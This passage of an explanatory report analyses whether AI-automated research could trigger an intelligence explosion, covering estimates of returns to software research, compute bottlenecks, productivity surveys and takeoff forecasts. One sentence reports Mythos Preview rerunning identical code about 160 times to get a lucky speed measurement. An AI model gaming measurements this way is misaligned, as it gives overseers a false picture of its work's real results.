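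In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the number of AIs doing the research, or the research may run short of something other than researchers.

### Diminishing returns and r

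Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Forethought describes the returns to software research with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. If E is all the research effort so far and S is the efficiency of the software, S is proportional to E^r. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates in proportion to S:

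dE/dt ∝ S ∝ E^r.

Growth is exponential when r is 1 and slower than exponential when r is below 1. When r is above 1, the equation's solution reaches infinity at a finite date.

Counting doublings gives the same result. To double S, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but there are also twice as many researchers as there were for the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days.

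| r | Length of each doubling | The next four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 41, 55, 74 and 100 days |
| 1 | The same as the last | 30 days each |
| 3 | 37% shorter than the last | 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days |

With r at 3, the doublings take about 81 days in total, after which the equation gives infinite efficiency. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, but nobody knows how far above human-level AI they lie. With r at 0.7, progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. Forethought thinks this is roughly as fast as AI improves today from better software and more hardware combined. So the first year after AI takes over the research could be dramatic even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

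Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research, because human research also has diminishing returns. When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

### Estimates close to the threshold

Forethought collected central estimates of r from several fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. It concluded that r for AI software as a whole was about 1 to 4, after allowing for new capabilities and for improvements made after pretraining.

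It then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2, because all the data come from years when computing power was growing. Researchers could always look for methods at a scale nobody had tried, and some of the best methods, such as the Transformer, help mainly at scale. The size of the cut is a judgement, but it matters because the old range starts at the threshold and the new one starts well below it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds the condition that the share of research tasks AI can perform must also grow fast enough. Better efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but this stops helping once only people can do the remaining work. The paper estimates the growth in AI's share of tasks from METR's time horizon, assuming that the lengths of research tasks are distributed like those of METR's test tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon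 automates about 60% of the work that still needs a person.

On that assumption, the return for capability is 3.45, far above the required 1. This estimate is probably too high, because METR's tasks have clear success criteria and a lot of research doesn't.

The return for efficiency, which corresponds to r, is much closer to the threshold. The logarithm of efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year and that of research staff by 0.86, so r is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. According to the paper, this figure should not be read as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The result is most sensitive to the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that rate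 would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for knowing the other five inputs together.

The figure of 0.86 counts only people, but the companies' computing power for experiments was also growing. Suppose this compute makes up half of research effort and has grown 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has. The logarithm of research effort has then grown by 1.03 a year, and r falls to 0.90. With the chips fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only √2, so the return that matters for an explosion is half of r, or 0.45. This calculation is original to this report and the half is a guess, but it shows that an estimate of r depends on an assumption about whether people or compute produced past progress.

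### When compute sets a ceiling

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a CES function, which stands for constant elasticity of substitution. With K for research compute and L for research labour, total research effort is

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

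When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort therefore can't exceed γ^(1/ρ)K, however many researchers there are. When σ is 1 or more, research effort has no ceiling. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows research effort relative to its starting level when compute stays fixed and γ is one half.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
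|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

The ceiling that compute sets on research effort can be high. At a σ of 0.8, for example, enough AI labour could still raise research effort 16-fold. People who call compute a bottleneck may therefore have very different futures in mind.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine this function with diminishing returns. If A is the quality of the algorithms, its rate of improvement is

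dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ.

The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Compute is fixed, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to A. The condition for an explosion then depends on σ:

| Substitution between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
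| Easy (σ > 1) | φ + λ > 1 |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Poor (σ < 1) | φ > 1 |

When substitution is easy, the condition for an explosion is the same as r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ). The condition is far more demanding when substitution is poor, because φ itself must be above 1. Each discovery would then make the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. Unless φ is above 1, even a high r would not produce an explosion on fixed chips if substitution is poor.

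### Two opposite results from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each covered one company in one year. Over that period wages rose a great deal relative to the price of compute, and the companies used far more compute per employee. It looks as if they could easily substitute compute for labour, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

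They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models had grown so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In the theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour can't replace missing experiments at all.

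The data are too weak to choose between these results. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute. This means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run stayed constant for a decade, and they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The higher estimate is also sensitive to their assumptions. It dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they priced compute differently.

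The two models differ on how large an experiment has to be. Forethought points out that better software lets experiments run on less computing power, so researchers might one day run tests the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. In Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model this doesn't help, because the same improvement makes the leading AI models more powerful, and experiments have to grow to match them.

Small experiments can reveal a lot about large models. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute. But a laboratory that ran only small experiments would have underestimated the Transformer. AI systems doing research might also get more from each experiment by finding bugs before it starts and stopping it once the result is clear. They could turn to work that needs little compute, such as building better tools for existing models. It is unclear whether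 that work would be enough to keep progress accelerating.

Training time is another obstacle, since a leading model can take months to train. Forethought thinks this would delay an explosion but not prevent it. If software became 30 times as efficient, a company could make its training runs a third as long and still give each one ten times as much effective compute.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could measure σ more directly by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. The extra labour could come from AI, which would be cheaper than hiring people. A rougher method is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

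### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function by asking how much a more capable model adds to research. In their simplest calibration, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency) > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate that each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency (an increase of about 1 in its natural logarithm) comes with a gain of 6.5 ECI points. The remaining term, the proportional increase in research effort per ECI point, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research effort by more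 than about 15%.

To see how close the companies are, Cunningham and colleagues looked back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI. That is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point, so the loop was not yet strong enough.

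The result is most sensitive to that 9%, which could be too high or too low. It may be too high because it is based on people's productivity, and total research effort also depends on compute. If the true overall gain was less than twofold, as Anthropic believes, the figure is below 4.3%. It may be too low because it is an average over 16 points, which wouldn't show a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of them added about 17%, which is above the threshold.

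Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has been growing. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. They also cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may soon fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would only halve the total compute needed. Similarly, a program that already uses chips at 50% of their peak speed can at most double its speed on those chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. A spurt could look very much like the start of an explosion while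 it lasts.

### What a fourfold gain is worth

The fourfold figure comes from an informal survey in which Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. People may be poor judges of their own speed, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

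Even if the fourfold productivity gain is real, it does not make AI progress four times as fast. Anthropic explains that researchers also need compute to test promising ideas at scale. It estimates that doubling the overall pace through higher productivity would take roughly a 40-fold gain. Greenblatt estimated that the fourfold gain would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

An original calculation shows how far apart these views are. Suppose that overall progress speeds up by a factor of M = U^a when researchers become U times as productive. Greenblatt's estimate gives a = ln 1.75/ln 4, or about 0.40, while Anthropic's gives a = ln 2/ln 40, or about 0.19. If Greenblatt is right, a 5.6-fold productivity gain would double the pace of progress, and a slightly better model might provide it. If Anthropic is right, the fourfold gain has made progress only 1.3 times as fast, and doubling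 the pace would take a fortyfold gain, which is a long way off.

But the gap depends on assuming that a is constant. A CES function with σ at 0.5 gives M = 1/(γ + (1 − γ)/U), where γ is again the weight on compute. Fitting γ separately to each view makes the views much more alike.

| | Constant exponent | CES function with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: overall speed-up from the fourfold gain | 1.75 | 1.75 |
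| Greenblatt: productivity gain needed to double progress | 5.6 | 8 |
| Anthropic: overall speed-up from the fourfold gain | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic: productivity gain needed to double progress | 40 | 40 |

With this function, the two estimates of the present speed-up almost agree. Anthropic's figure of 40 is so large because labour alone could achieve a speed-up of at most 2.05, barely more than a doubling. Greenblatt's ceiling would be 2.3. Anthropic may therefore believe both that AI is already speeding up its research substantially and that much more AI labour would add little.

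The quality of the labour also matters. In a separate survey of 18 people at Anthropic, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Staff complained about its judgement, how it checked its own work, and how it handled vague, week-long tasks.

In one attempt to make a program faster, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. In an outside test, it rediscovered four of the five main insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but it was overconfident and didn't test its hypotheses well enough. These faults would be especially harmful if compute is the bottleneck, because a researcher with poor judgement wastes it.

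DeepMind found that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its code. This is also consistent with AI having made one part of research much easier without changing the rest.

### Models of the whole takeoff

Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* was an early attempt to combine these feedbacks into a forecast. He estimated that going from 20% to full automation would take about three years. He counted a task as automated if companies could profitably hand it to AI within a year of trying and there were enough chips to replace everyone who did it.

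The model is called compute-centric because it translates each level of automation into an amount of effective compute. The length of takeoff is roughly the gap between the amounts for its starting and ending levels, divided by how quickly effective compute grows. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, as in the earlier conversions, a thousandfold gap takes 2.7 years to cross and a ten-thousandfold gap takes 3.5, ignoring any help from AI. The result depends heavily on the size of this gap, which nobody has measured.

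Davidson also explains why economic growth could lag behind. In his model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology stayed the same. Compute may limit AI research in the same way.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, currently estimates that it will take 1.5 years to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This isn't directly comparable with Davidson's three years, which start when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks. AI could reach that point long before it fully automated software engineering.

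*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a simple model around a period of 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and with the same compute, AI at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as AI at the start. In an example Gan gives, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The following figures are this report's own calculations based on these assumptions. They start from Gan's 18 months and remove one cause at a time to work out what each contributes.

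| What speeds up research during the takeoff | Length of the takeoff |
|---|---|
| Growing compute and better AI researchers | 18 months |
| Growing compute only | 30 months |
| Better AI researchers only | 32 months |
| Neither | 81 months |

Removing either cause lengthens the takeoff by about a year, so on these numbers the scaling account and the research account explain almost equal shares of its speed. If AI stopped improving as a researcher, the takeoff would still last only two and a half years, because the supply of chips grows so fast.

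The result depends most on how fast research is moving when the takeoff begins. Halving the starting speed would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 27. Lowering the final speed-up from 10 to 3 would lengthen it to 23 months, and raising it to 100 would shorten it to 12. All these inputs are judgements, and none of the research on r or σ is precise enough to confirm them.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden later studied the case in which only software improves. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they give about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace of compute and software combined, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time. Their central value for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers outcomes from a rapid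 slowdown to an explosion.

### Forecasts in late 2026

In August 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues, a panel of experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. That could happen without an intelligence explosion if each successor is only a little better than the last or takes just as long to train.

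The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, even though Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

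AI's work in mathematics is good evidence that AI can do difficult research, but weaker evidence that AI research will speed up as much. A mathematician needs no large experiments, and software can check a finished proof. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that AI should speed up fields that rely on reasoning or simulation more than those that need slow or expensive experiments. AI research is between the two. An AI can test a faster program in seconds, but it may need weeks on thousands of chips to find out whether a new way of training a large model works.
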